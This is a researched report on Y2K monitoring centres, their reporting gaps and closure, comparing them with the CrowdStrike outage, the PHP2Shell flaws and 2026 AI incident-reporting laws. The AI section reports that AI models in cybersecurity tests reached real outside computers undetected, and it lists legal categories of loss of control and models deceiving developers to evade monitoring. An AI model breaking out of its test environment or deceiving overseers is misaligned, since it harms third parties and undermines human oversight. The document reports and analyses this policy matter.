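The fault that affected the most people became known on 6 January, when credit card companies told financial regulators that some customers were being charged twice. Willemssen reported more than 470,000 duplicate charges. Card companies normally saw 2,000 to 3,000 duplicates a day, according to the IY2KCC, so this was between five and eight months' worth. The duplicates came from more than 7,000 small merchants and mail-order firms that had not updated their payment software. The software's maker, CyberCash, had offered a free upgrade and said it had notified users in February 1999.

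The card companies stopped settling payments for these merchants until they installed the upgrade. By 19 January more than 5,800 had installed it, and a week later officials at two card companies said they had corrected the vast majority of the duplicates. The merchants' sales had gone through normally, and the duplicates appeared only when the software sent the day's charges for settlement.

### Winding down, 4 to 7 January

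The centers had begun to close before the card companies reported. On 4 January the Pentagon shut its Y2K operations center, and FEMA's regional centers finished their monitoring duties. South Korea had ended its round-the-clock watch, and Bulgaria was about to do the same. The IY2KCC held its last scheduled conference call, and its steering committee announced that it was "appropriate to reduce the level of monitoring" (International Y2K Cooperation Center, *Statement of International Y2K Steering Committee*, 2000). The committee expected small faults to continue for weeks but thought the organizations concerned could handle them as usual.

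When the ICC ended full operations on 7 January, it switched off ICRS reporting. Only the federal agencies' daily e-mails continued, and states and industries no longer had to file. The card companies' report had arrived on 6 January, and Sudan's arrived on 12 January.

From then on the IY2KCC mostly compiled lists. Nextgov published a preliminary version in January (*Y2K global glitch list complete*, 2000). The center's summary, released on 3 February, listed more than 50 types of confirmed fault. Government services accounted for the most, followed by health care. Japan, which had a low reporting threshold, had collected 47 faults. Sweden, which also had a comprehensive reporting system, had found 87 by mid-January, including faults in parking meters and in a hospital system that could not register newborns.

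### The leap-day watch

The ICC returned to full operation from 28 February to 1 March for the leap day. The IY2KCC planned only an informal watch. Hamre had said in January that the Pentagon would keep a special watch on the satellite system that had failed at New Year. He also planned to check computers again on 31 December 2000, because some count the days of the year and might stop at 365.

In New Zealand, 29 February began at 11:00 GMT on 28 February (6 a.m. in Washington). Merchants there had trouble verifying bank transactions, and government experts thought the fault might have affected as many as 4,000 payment terminals, according to CBS News' *Y2K Bug's Last Gasp*. In Japan, 1,200 cash machines at post offices shut down, although officials were not sure the date was the cause. Weather stations there recorded heavy rain on a sunny day, and seismographs at more than 20 sites skipped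 to 1 March. Singapore's subway rejected some riders' cards. The Jakarta Stock Exchange had closed for the day as a precaution.

The US electricity industry's council reported shortly after midnight on 29 February (05:00 GMT) that every power system in the United States and Canada had green status. The faults that followed were small. A baggage check-in system at Reagan National Airport near Washington did not recognize the date, so passengers had to queue inside. Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska had trouble with computers that tracked its aircraft parts and vehicles. Koskinen told reporters that he had received no reports of major problems and that the day had been quieter than New Year's Day. The Senate committee, which published its final report the same day, had by then counted more than 250 Y2K faults in about 75 countries.

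## What the monitoring achieved and what it missed

The ICC had the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical equipment, check the internet story about a faulty hospital dispensing system. The story proved false, and this is the ICC's best-documented success. Willemssen told Congress that agencies had also dismissed other false reports, but he described only this one. He did not say how long the check took or how many people had already read the story.

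The FDA might have caught the problem without the ICC. It had its own web page for urgent news about medical devices, where it posted a warning only after a brief investigation, according to the FDA's *Archived Medical Device Y2K Problem Reports and Alerts* (2000). The ICC added a person whose job that weekend was to read news about hospitals and call someone who could check it.

The IY2KCC sent out its dialysis alert before anyone had established the cause, which Britain later said did not appear to be Y2K. Sending it without waiting for the cause was probably right, because the machine could spread infection. But although the monitoring corrected one mistaken Y2K story, it circulated the dialysis fault under a Y2K label that was probably wrong.

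### Public calm

In its final report, the International Y2K Cooperation Center claimed that countries' reports to Global Status Watch had ended up "greatly reassuring the public". The report's summary gives figures on publicity, including more than 9 million hits on the center's website and 6,000 media citations, but none on how people felt. The White House's Y2K site normally drew about 45,000 hits a week and drew more than 3 million over the rollover, according to a review that Willemssen's office published in September 2000. People clearly wanted the information, but hit counts don't distinguish frightened visitors from curious ones.

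The closest thing to an independent measurement came from the Netherlands. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, coordinators on the last conference call heard that 80 percent of the Dutch public viewed the Y2K operations and their outcome positively. The figure comes from one country and reflects opinions of the whole Y2K effort, including repairs, given when people already knew that almost nothing had gone wrong.

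The timing also casts some doubt on the center's claim. Global Status Watch opened on 29 December, by which time most people had presumably decided whether to withdraw cash or stock up on supplies. The IY2KCC acknowledged that at least one bank ran out of cash and closed for a day, and that year-end US food and drug sales were well above normal. Koskinen said in the US Department of State's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that the public "did not overreact", and the IY2KCC thought there had been no real panic because people believed the world was ready.

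If that is the reason, most of the credit belongs to the readiness reports of the previous months. This agrees with the IY2KCC's own conclusion that detailed facts about which systems were ready and what the backup plans were had kept people's confidence. It also found that bland assurances had not worked, and that rumors and predictions of doom had spread where governments said too little. Live reports could still have mattered if a frightening story had spread on the night of the rollover, but none spread widely enough to test them.

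### Readiness to act

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, whose staff ran a desk at the ICC, judged that having senior officials there "would have been of great benefit" in a major crisis. No such crisis occurred. The failure of the satellite ground station did not test the idea either, because the Defense Department handled it internally and the ICC only received reports.

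The committee also noted that the rollover was the first time emergency managers in all 50 states and the territories had been on duty at once, in direct contact with FEMA, to wait for a single hazard. This showed that the country could staff such a watch, but it did not test how FEMA would have responded if 20 governors had asked for the same generators.

There is better evidence that having technicians at work helped. Agencies, banks and stock exchanges spent the holiday weekend testing their systems, and Willemssen considered this a key reason why faults had so little effect once offices reopened. One country told Global Status Watch on 2 January that it had run numerous tests in banks, government offices and industry and corrected minor problems on the spot. Banks can do this without a national command center, but the centers may have encouraged it, since managers who knew the government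 would ask for a report twice a day had a reason to check their systems.

### Warnings from earlier time zones

Planners had hoped for early warnings from New Zealand, but there appears to be no documented case of a report from an early time zone leading someone further west to repair a system before midnight.

There was little to pass on, since the early reports described in *World Checking In* were all good. Some of the faults that did occur also struck everywhere at once. Reuters' *Three Nuke Plants Burp* (1999) reported that, according to a spokesman for the electricity industry's council, about 30 percent of the computers in the industry's control and telecommunications systems ran on Greenwich time. Three clocks had failed at Greenwich midnight and staff had fixed them with a reset, but the spokesman would not say where they were.

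Reports of local faults could also come too late and with too little detail. Japan announced at 9 p.m. Washington time that a system for monitoring radiation around a reactor in Ishikawa was still collecting data but could not send it to the local government. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Status of the Ishikawa Prefecture Monitoring System* (2000), officials had not yet confirmed Y2K as the cause. An engineer on the American east coast with similar equipment would have had three hours until midnight and no diagnosis to work from.

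The dialysis alert came closest to being a cross-border warning, but it went out only after every country had entered 2000. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reported in February that it knew of no injuries, but it did not mention any hospital that changed what it was doing because of the alert.

Countries did warn each other successfully in the months before the rollover, through conferences, bulletins and websites, when there was still time to use what others had learned. Koskinen's favorite example was elevators. When work on Y2K began, people assumed elevators were at risk, and it took about a year of testing to find that they were not. A country that started late could skip them. In mid-1999 the US chemical industry and the Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure that listed the few systems at risk in a chemical plant and explained how to fix them. The cost of repairing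 mainframe software fell from one or two dollars per line of code in 1996 to a few pennies, as programmers got better tools.

### The 32 countries with nothing to report

The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Germany and Norway, had reported no incidents on the IY2KCC's website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. If all 32 took part in Global Status Watch, they made up about a fifth of its 159 participants.

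The committee's list of faults in Australia gives examples of what was missing, including ticket machines for Sydney's electric trains that registered the wrong date and a software company that calculated its payroll from 1900. Neither fault would have changed a national color, so Australia's coordinator could have been right to report green for transport. Countries could also use the site to record events that left a service at normal capacity, and some did, but they did not have to.

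The IY2KCC's summary of 3 February has the same gaps. It names 40 countries and territories, but none of the six listed above has an entry, even though the accompanying press release mentions the Scottish dialysis machine. Ruwa, a Zimbabwean town of about 5,000 people, has an entry because its billing computer failed. Zimbabwe's officials were probably more willing than Germany's to report small faults, or had more time to do so.

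Britain reported nothing even though, according to Willemssen, its Government Millennium Centre knew that some shops had trouble a few days before the rollover with card readers that looked four days ahead. The fault affected about 5 percent of the terminals that banks supplied, and it was largely over by the morning of 30 December. A coordinator might reasonably have left out a problem that was already solved, but readers in other countries could not have learned from the official site that this type of terminal had failed.

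The committee could not check each incident it listed from news reports or confirm that Y2K had caused it, and some entries look doubtful. One is an emergency telephone fault in Minneapolis on 30 January, listed as the result of a system upgrade. Another is a clothing chain that went bankrupt partly because of its Y2K spending. So the committee's total of more than 250 faults in about 75 countries probably leaves out a great many real ones and includes a few that do not belong.

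### Where incidents dropped out

Much of what the centers saw depended on the reporting threshold. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a low one, and at least seven American reactors reported faults overnight, all in support systems. At Palo Verde, a clock for noncritical displays failed to synchronize with satellites. Rebooting fixed most of the faults. In EHS Today's *Nuclear Plants Sail Smoothly Through Y2K*, a senior commission official said these reports reflected the low threshold. Under the ICRS codes, a factory with the same faulty clock could have stayed green and left the remarks blank. The seven reactors were about 7 percent of the 103 in total, but there is no comparable figure for refineries or water plants.

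Companies had no duty to report. Koskinen said on 3 January that some were "probably" having computer glitches and not telling the government. The Senate committee agreed that neither companies nor countries had any incentive to report problems. The IY2KCC wrote that many more glitches had probably occurred than became public, because staff had fixed them quickly. A company that reported a fault risked embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits, and gained little if it had already fixed the problem.

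American embassies could report only what ordinary residents would notice. Diplomats in Kazakhstan would have seen that the lights were on, but not that workers were running one power station by hand. The outside world learned that only when Kazakhstan reported it.

Even a loss of service could be missing from Global Status Watch. Willemssen told Congress on 27 January that none of the Y2K errors on the site had reduced a country's services. A week later, the IY2KCC's summary included a date fault that had cut off communication between Zambia and Malawi until engineers fixed it. By the site's definitions, Zambia's communications should have been rated at least yellow. The coordinator may have reported the fault late or through another channel, or may have thought the loss of one route to one neighbor was too minor to report.

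Officials also spoke publicly before reports from the field had arrived. Soon after Greenwich midnight, the transport and energy secretaries said the change had gone smoothly, according to Nextgov's *U.S. Y2K central reports only minor problems* (1999). Computerworld's *U.S. Officials Cautious, Upbeat on Y2K Prospects* (2000) quoted the transport department's chief information officer as saying, "It went perfectly." But wind-shear warning systems had just failed at eight sites, and some may still have been down when he spoke. The table compares this and two other early accounts with later ones.

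| Subject | Early account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| US transport systems on Greenwich time | "It went perfectly" | Wind-shear warnings failed at eight sites, for up to 2 hours 12 minutes |
| Slot machines in Delaware | 150 broke down | 800 shut down |
| Medicare claims dated 1900 or 2099 | About 11,000 at one contractor in the first two weeks of January | At least 50,475 at 45 contractors by mid-February |

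The early Medicare figure was correct at the time, but it grew over the following weeks as more hospitals and doctors sent in bills and those with old software kept getting the date wrong. The ICC's ICRS had stopped taking reports on 7 January, so it could not have tracked that growth even if everyone had reported honestly.

### Good forecasts and poor incident reports

The IY2KCC drew the lesson to "value self-reporting", which seems to contradict all this. It found that national coordinators had almost always predicted their countries' results more accurately than outsiders had, and that most had erred toward caution.

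Koskinen gave some support for this at a House hearing on 27 January. Asked how Italy and other countries that seemed far behind had come through so well, he said many countries had reported less progress than they had made, according to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000). The Senate committee thought outsiders had also missed how much repair work countries did in the last two months of 1999 and how hard multinational companies had pushed the countries where they operated. National officials were better placed to notice both.

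The center's lesson is about predictions of whether services would work, while the Senate's finding is about incidents after the date had passed, so both can be true. The coordinators' incentives changed at midnight. An official who promised in November that the power would stay on would have to answer to the public in January if it failed. But if the same official left a faulty payroll program off a website in January, nobody was likely to find out or mind, and listing it would only bring questions from journalists. Officials could therefore forecast carefully and still record incidents carelessly.

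The lesson about forecasts also rests on an easy test. Nearly every country had a quiet night, so a coordinator who would have said "we are ready" regardless of the facts was as accurate as one who had checked. The center would have needed some countries with serious problems to learn whether self-reports could be trusted when the news was bad. It did show that outsiders had been too pessimistic, and one reason it gave was that they rarely asked what effects a "failure" would have.

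### Repairs, monitoring and luck

Most verdicts that officials published in 2000 concern the repairs. The Senate committee judged that the $100 billion spent across the United States had been necessary, but the ICC's budget was at most one two-thousandth of that. Stephen Horn, who chaired the House hearing, argued that the boards of public companies would not have let their firms waste hundreds of millions of dollars. That is a fair argument for the repairs, but it doesn't apply to the ICC, because no board had to decide whether to pay for it.

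There is also separate evidence that the repairs mattered. Koskinen told a State Department interviewer that Los Angeles County had examined thousands of systems and estimated that about 60 percent of its "intelligent systems" would have stopped. The duplicate card charges come close to a natural experiment, since they occurred at merchants who had not installed a free upgrade. They are much weaker evidence for the value of live monitoring. Card companies routinely look for duplicates, and they told the regulators. Customers already had the extra charges by the time the ICC could have heard of them.

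Critics also questioned the repairs, or at least their cost. The IY2KCC calculated an index of spending in 50 countries, adjusted for how many automated systems each had, which ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Critics noted that countries seemed to have similar outcomes despite these differences. The center answered that countries that depended more on computers had to spend more, that some countries' costs were easier to see than others', and that those who started late got cheaper tools. As early as 4 January, Mexico's coordinator reported a new opinion that Y2K had been "much ado about nothing". At the House hearing, Representative Constance Morella asked how a winter storm that week could have caused more damage than Y2K.

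The quiet night shows that essential services kept running that weekend on the systems as people had repaired and staffed them, but not how many systems would have failed without that work. It is even weaker evidence about the monitoring, because repairs can be judged partly by the faults that testers found beforehand, while a watch center's value can be seen only when something goes wrong. In his statement of 3 January on the International Information Programs website, McConnell thanked millions of Y2K workers and "good luck".

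A quiet night does not show that the faults were gone. According to the Senate committee, many countries and organizations had put off the problem by turning their computers' clocks back. In one government building in Kazakhstan, the system that ran the elevators and air conditioning failed during the rollover and worked normally again once its date was set back to 1999. On Global Status Watch, a country that had repaired its software and one that had set its clocks back would both have been green.

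## Closing the centers in 2000, and who watches for computer failures now

OMB had never intended to keep the ICC. According to Government Executive, Koskinen told senators in July 1999 that the center would shrink in mid-January to a small core staff that would work until June. On 1 February 2000, however, Senator Bennett, who had questioned the center's cost, backed a proposal by Richard Clarke of the National Security Council and asked the administration to keep the center and use it for computer security. Dorobek (2000), in *Bennett recommends shifting Y2K resources to security*, reported that within weeks OMB would probably recommend dismantling the center and giving its equipment to FEMA.

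### Clarke's proposal and OMB's answer

Clarke wanted a place from which officials could rebuild computer systems after an attack. Security officials told Dorobek, in *Security advocates find it tough to ride Y2K coattails*, that the government had worked on protecting its systems but had paid little attention to restoring them. The ICC was in the same building as the Critical Infrastructure Assurance Office, which was helping to plan the defense of important networks. That office's director, John Tritak, had told the Senate in 1999 that there was a "natural relationship" between its work and the ICC's. But Koskinen had deliberately kept the ICC out of repairing systems, so Clarke's proposal would have given it a new role.

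Denial-of-service attacks in February seemed to support him. Attackers flooded popular shopping websites with so much traffic that customers could not use them. Clinton met computer industry leaders and asked them to help protect the country's networks. After the meeting, AT&T, Cisco and KPMG, which had helped build the ICC, offered to pay its operating costs for a year if the government paid for hosting it, according to Britt and Dorobek. At the end of the month, Bennett told the Deseret News that the attacks showed the need for a coordinated defense and that the center would suit the work.

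After the attacks, Clinton sent department heads a memo directing agencies to two existing bodies for software tools (Clinton 2000, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The Federal Computer Incident Response Center helped civilian agencies. The National Infrastructure Protection Center, an interagency office at the FBI, had by its own account been responsible since 1998 for warning of cyberattacks and responding to them.

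Sally Katzen of OMB gave Britt and Dorobek several reasons for closing the ICC:

- The administration had created it for Y2K alone and had said that it would close.
- FEMA had lent the center much of its equipment, and Clinton's budget proposal for 2001 assumed that FEMA would get the equipment. If the ICC kept it, FEMA would have a shortfall.
- Y2K had a fixed date, while cybersecurity was "a much more challenging phenomenon", so success with one did not promise success with the other.
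- The center had worked because of the partnerships between people, and those did not depend on "real estate, swivel chairs and modular desks".

Nobody had asked Koskinen about the center's future, but he agreed with the last point. He also said the White House had to consider budget problems and strained relationships within the agencies. Critics accepted that the relationships mattered most, and feared people would lose touch without a place to meet. Jeffrey Hunker, who worked on infrastructure protection at the National Security Council, said officials had worried throughout the rollover about a denial-of-service attack and that the ICC had been an effective place to coordinate.

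OMB prevailed and set the center's closure for 31 March, according to Nextgov's *Year 2000 center closing shop* (2000). The President's Council shut down at about the same time. FEMA received about $4 million worth of equipment, including 300 computers, 12 videoconferencing systems and 16 flat screens, and planned to spread it among its offices around the country. Its spokesman said the agency was not re-creating a command center.

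Accounts of the closing date differ. News On 6's *Y2K Hubbub Largely Forgotten* gives March, Dorobek's *Y2K center director laments what might have been* (2000) gives May, and Nextgov's *Y2K lesson* (2000) gives the end of June for the official closing. Most likely, operations ended in March, workers removed the equipment in May, and the paperwork was finished in June. By the end of the year, George W. Bush's transition team was using the 90,000 square feet of offices.

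An official at one of the companies complained that the government answered their offer only after it had taken the center apart. Gordon Bendick of AT&T was more sympathetic and said OMB had made a hard economic decision. Kind called the closure a missed "golden opportunity" to use the ICC as a model for protecting infrastructure. His staff had trained more than 400 people in 56 states and territories to use its reporting system. FEMA inherited the system too, and the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that FEMA and the states were considering how to use it.

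OMB had the better argument about whether to keep the room. The ICC had depended on officials on loan from their agencies and on two reports a day from everyone else, and both had stopped by the end of January. The companies' offer would have paid for a year of operations, but as reported it did not require anyone to send the center information. Getting companies to report cyberattacks would have been harder than getting them to report date faults, because date faults were common in 1999, while a company that admitted a break-in could lose customers.

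The critics were right, though, that nobody had a plan for keeping the relationships. The Senate committee found that funding for infrastructure protection was spread over 15 agencies overseen by nine congressional committees, none of which was responsible for the whole subject. Bennett had suggested a new committee on technology to the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, to fix this, but other committees feared losing jurisdiction, and Bennett conceded that Lott was "justifiably suspicious" of creating another one.

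Bennett's own committee closed on schedule on 29 February. In a speech the day before, printed in the Congressional Record as *The Y2K Committee* (2000), he recalled the saying that nothing is as permanent as a temporary government program and said he was proud to prove it wrong. He was still asking Clinton to make an exception for the ICC.

### The coordinators look for a new subject

Closing the IY2KCC caused less argument, and it shut on schedule at the start of March 2000. CBS News reported that private businesses were by then handing their Y2K work back to ordinary maintenance teams.

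The coordinators discussed keeping their network going. On their last scheduled conference call, on 4 January, someone suggested that the group work on bringing the internet to as many people as possible, including questions of bandwidth and education. Several participants were keen and wanted to set up a committee. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the World Bank's coordinator thought the proposal was unlikely to succeed in that form because many similar programs already existed, and the UN's representative named the United Nations Development Programme as one body doing such work. McConnell agreed that they should first find out what others were doing.

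The proposal would not have preserved the monitoring in any case. Internet access is a long-term development problem, and collecting reports from power companies over the New Year did not specially qualify a coordinator to work on it. The coordinators could have kept their contact list and called each other once a year to check the numbers, which would have been a smaller, cheaper and perhaps more useful project.

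Koskinen was also unsure what would come of the network. In an interview on 18 January, he said there was now a list of 173 national coordinators and South American countries were talking about continuing to share information on electricity, oil and gas. But he thought groups "won't do well just meeting for the sake of meeting", according to the National Communications System. He expected cooperation to survive mostly within regions.

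In its final report, the International Y2K Cooperation Center attributed its success to three conditions: every country faced the same threat, each depended on its neighbors, and the deadline could not move. After the leap day, the deadline had passed and little of the threat remained. The center suggested that its informal network could be a model for other problems, and the Senate committee thought a similar international body could be useful for future technology issues, but neither proposed who would pay for one.

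### Bodies that never closed

Telecommunications already had a monitoring center that was staffed permanently, not only for a known date. The National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications (NCC), which dated from 1984, brought telephone companies and government staff together to deal with outages. It was in almost daily contact with the industry, so it did not have to build those relationships in six months, as the ICC did.

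For the rollover, the NCC added a shared database and took reports from 82 American and foreign telecommunications companies. Companies could report anonymously or share certain details only with a chosen group, which dealt with the embarrassment that kept companies in other industries quiet. More than 90 company command centers sent their status, and the number of reports rose from 20 on the first day to nearly 260 around midnight on New Year's Eve. Only three faults became shared trouble reports. Two of them were overseas, and regional companies handled those. When the watch ended on 4 January, the NCC went back to its normal work.

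In 2003 the Department of Homeland Security took over the NCC, Tritak's old office, and the two centers in Clinton's memo (the federal incident response center and most of the FBI-based center). In 2009, nine years after OMB closed the ICC, the department opened a shared operations floor that put the telecommunications staff next to its computer emergency team. This was close to the permanent center that Clarke had wanted. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018, now runs the floor.

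In 2020, EU countries started a network of governments instead of a single center, called the European cyber crisis liaison organization network, or EU-CyCLONe. The EU's NIS 2 Directive on cybersecurity gave it a legal basis from 2023. The directive requires the network to develop "shared situational awareness" for large-scale incidents, defined as those that overwhelm one country or significantly affect at least two. The definition covers accidents as well as attacks.

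The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is the nearest successor to the IY2KCC's contact directory. It was founded in 1990, before the Y2K centers, and links the teams that deal with computer break-ins at companies, universities and governments.

| Body | Job | Staff and money | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA (United States) | Warns of threats to computer networks and infrastructure and helps with the response | About 3,400 staff in early 2025, of whom roughly a third left that year; the White House requested about $2.4 billion for fiscal 2026 | Agencies, companies and the public |
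| EU-CyCLONe | Coordinates EU governments in large cyber incidents and informs political leaders | Officials from national authorities; the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides the secretariat | Governments and EU institutions |
| FIRST | Helps response teams find and trust each other, and maintains common standards | A nonprofit with more than 800 member teams in over 100 countries, which pay fees | Its members |

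CISA's requested budget is nearly 50 times what the ICC cost, before allowing for inflation, but most of it pays for protecting networks rather than watching them. None of the three has the ICC's task of reporting whether water, payments and hospitals are working across a country. They deal with computer incidents and look at services when an incident affects them.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

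A fault unrelated to any attack severely tested these bodies in 2024. The American company CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of the Windows operating system. It sends customers' computers new instructions for detecting attacks, often several times a day. At 04:09 GMT on 19 July 2024, it sent out a faulty file that made its software read memory it should not have touched. Windows crashed, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

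CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 GMT, 78 minutes later. But computers that could no longer start were unable to download the corrected version, so staff at hospitals, banks and airports often had to go to each machine and delete the file. Microsoft estimated the next day that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 percent of the total. Airlines around the world canceled thousands of flights.

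This was a correlated failure much like the Greenwich-time faults of 2000, since the file reached every country at once, so Australia could not warn the others. Local time still mattered, because computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes were not affected. The update went out at 2:09 p.m. in Sydney, when offices were full, but at 5:09 a.m. in London.

The company was the first to have a reliable account of the cause. Within the 78 minutes, it knew which file was responsible, and it told its customers at about the same time. Its chief executive announced publicly, shortly before 10:00 GMT, that the outage was not a cyberattack. The Australian government's cyber security coordinator had already said that afternoon, local time, that nothing suggested an attack. CISA's first public alert is time-stamped 11:30 a.m. in Washington, more than 11 hours after the faulty update. In it,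 the agency described the problem, referred readers to the company's instructions and said it was working with partners at home and abroad.

The effects were much harder to see than the cause. CrowdStrike could tell how many of its customers' machines had stopped reporting, but not whether one ran an operating theater or a lobby display. Airlines knew about their own flights, and health services about their own appointments. Microsoft gave a count of devices but not what people used them for. No official body published a table of services by country like the IY2KCC's Global Status Watch, so a minister who wanted a global picture would have had to assemble it from company statements and the news.

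The CrowdStrike fault easily met the EU's definition of a large-scale incident. But EU-CyCLONe's job is to inform governments, and a hospital manager in Spain who needed to restart 500 computers would have gone to CrowdStrike. The company published its repair instructions for everyone, so they reached other countries within hours. Official information about which services were down mostly stayed within each country.

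### PHP2Shell, October 2026

Two years later operators had some warning. Most of the world's websites use the programming language PHP. *PHP Issues Emergency Patches for Two Critical RCEs* (Reyes, 2026) reports that the security company watchTowr found two critical flaws in PHP. Both let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. The developers planned to release a fix before the details became public, but word leaked early, and someone posted a working attack tool called PHP2Shell online with a video showing how it worked.

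The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, then told organizations to prepare for a patch. Kelly (2026), in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*, dates the foundation's advisory to "Monday 20 October", but 20 October was a Tuesday, so the advisory may have appeared a day earlier. eSecurity Planet's *PHP Warns of Two Critical Flaws as Emergency Patches Near* (2026) covered the warning on 20 October. The patches were due at 14:00 GMT on 21 October, according to Reyes. So for about a day, the operators of most of the world's websites faced something like the Y2K rollover, because they all needed staff on duty at a known hour.

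Operators dealing with the PHP flaws had far less time to prepare than Y2K teams did in the 1990s. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to check that it had installed. Y2K teams also found that their organizations had no list of their own systems, but they had years to write one. PHP's developers released fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5. Sites on version 8.1 or older were the hardest to fix, according to Digital Matters' *PHP2Shell* (2026).

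No single organization had the whole picture. The researchers knew the flaws, and the developers knew which versions were at risk. Amazon had recorded an attempt to use the flaws four days before the patches came out, though it may have recognized the attempt only later, when it knew what to search for. On the morning of 21 October, Reyes wrote that nobody had confirmed any attacks. Later that day, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reported that sensors run by several private security companies had detected attempts before the patches arrived.

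Governments mostly relayed the advice. Security agencies told organizations to patch immediately or take their systems offline, according to the headline of Kelly's article. Under the ICC's color codes, a site that its owners took offline would have been red even if no attacker had got in, because the precaution stopped the service. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *PHP releases emergency fixes* that by 22 October some of the world's biggest websites were saying hackers had targeted them.

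Information crossed borders faster than in 1999. Anyone could download the patches and read the advisory. Both flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which FIRST maintains, and this shared score saved every country from making its own assessment. But the score measures how much harm a flaw could do, so it would have been the same no matter how many servers attackers had broken into.

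Actual harm was harder to measure, because Amazon and the security companies had recorded attempts to use the flaws, which do not show whether attackers got in. On 26 October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported a further flaw in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, and it would not get an emergency patch.

An absence of reports would also have been less reassuring than it was on 1 January 2000. People notice when their power fails, but an intruder who takes over a web server usually wants the site to keep running normally, so its owner may have nothing to report for months.

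## How AI failures are reported to governments in 2026

AI systems have already broken into computers without the victims noticing. In July and August 2026, the AI company Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs of its Claude models and found three incidents in which models had reached real computers outside the test. The tests ran at an outside partner whose network isolation was misconfigured. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that the two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

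The developer may therefore be the only one who knows that something has gone wrong, so what governments know depends heavily on what developers are required to report.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that they must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

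- Someone gets unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

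A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

Under California law, a developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. State officials may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments. The reports are exempt from California's public records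 law, and the state will publish only anonymized totals, once a year starting in 2027.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are the part of SB 53 closest to positive reporting, because they are required even when nothing has gone wrong. They are due every three months by default, while the ICC wanted a report every 12 hours.

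New York's RAISE Act uses the same four definitions with a shorter deadline. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it happened or know enough to reasonably believe it did. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may pass them to "other governmental entities". The act does not define that phrase, so whether it includes foreign governments is unclear.

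Large developers must also give New York three named contacts, a smaller version of the directory that Y2K coordinators took home from the UN in 1998. The developers will share the running costs of the state's AI oversight office. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time employee in September. The office opened registration on 10 November, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A week later the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, also starts in 2027.

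The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm. Article 55, in force since August 2025, applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

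Article 73 of the same act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. It was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for most high-risk systems until December 2027 and for AI built into regulated products until August 2028, so Article 73 has little to apply to until then.

China has the shortest deadlines, though its rules cover network incidents in general rather than AI specifically. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large models to monitor safety incidents and submit the results of their safety work to the science ministry, but sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents.

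| Rule and status | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives it | Can it go abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority for the 24-hour report | The law names only American recipients |
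| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations whose models are developed or used in New York | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another authority for the 24-hour report | Unclear |
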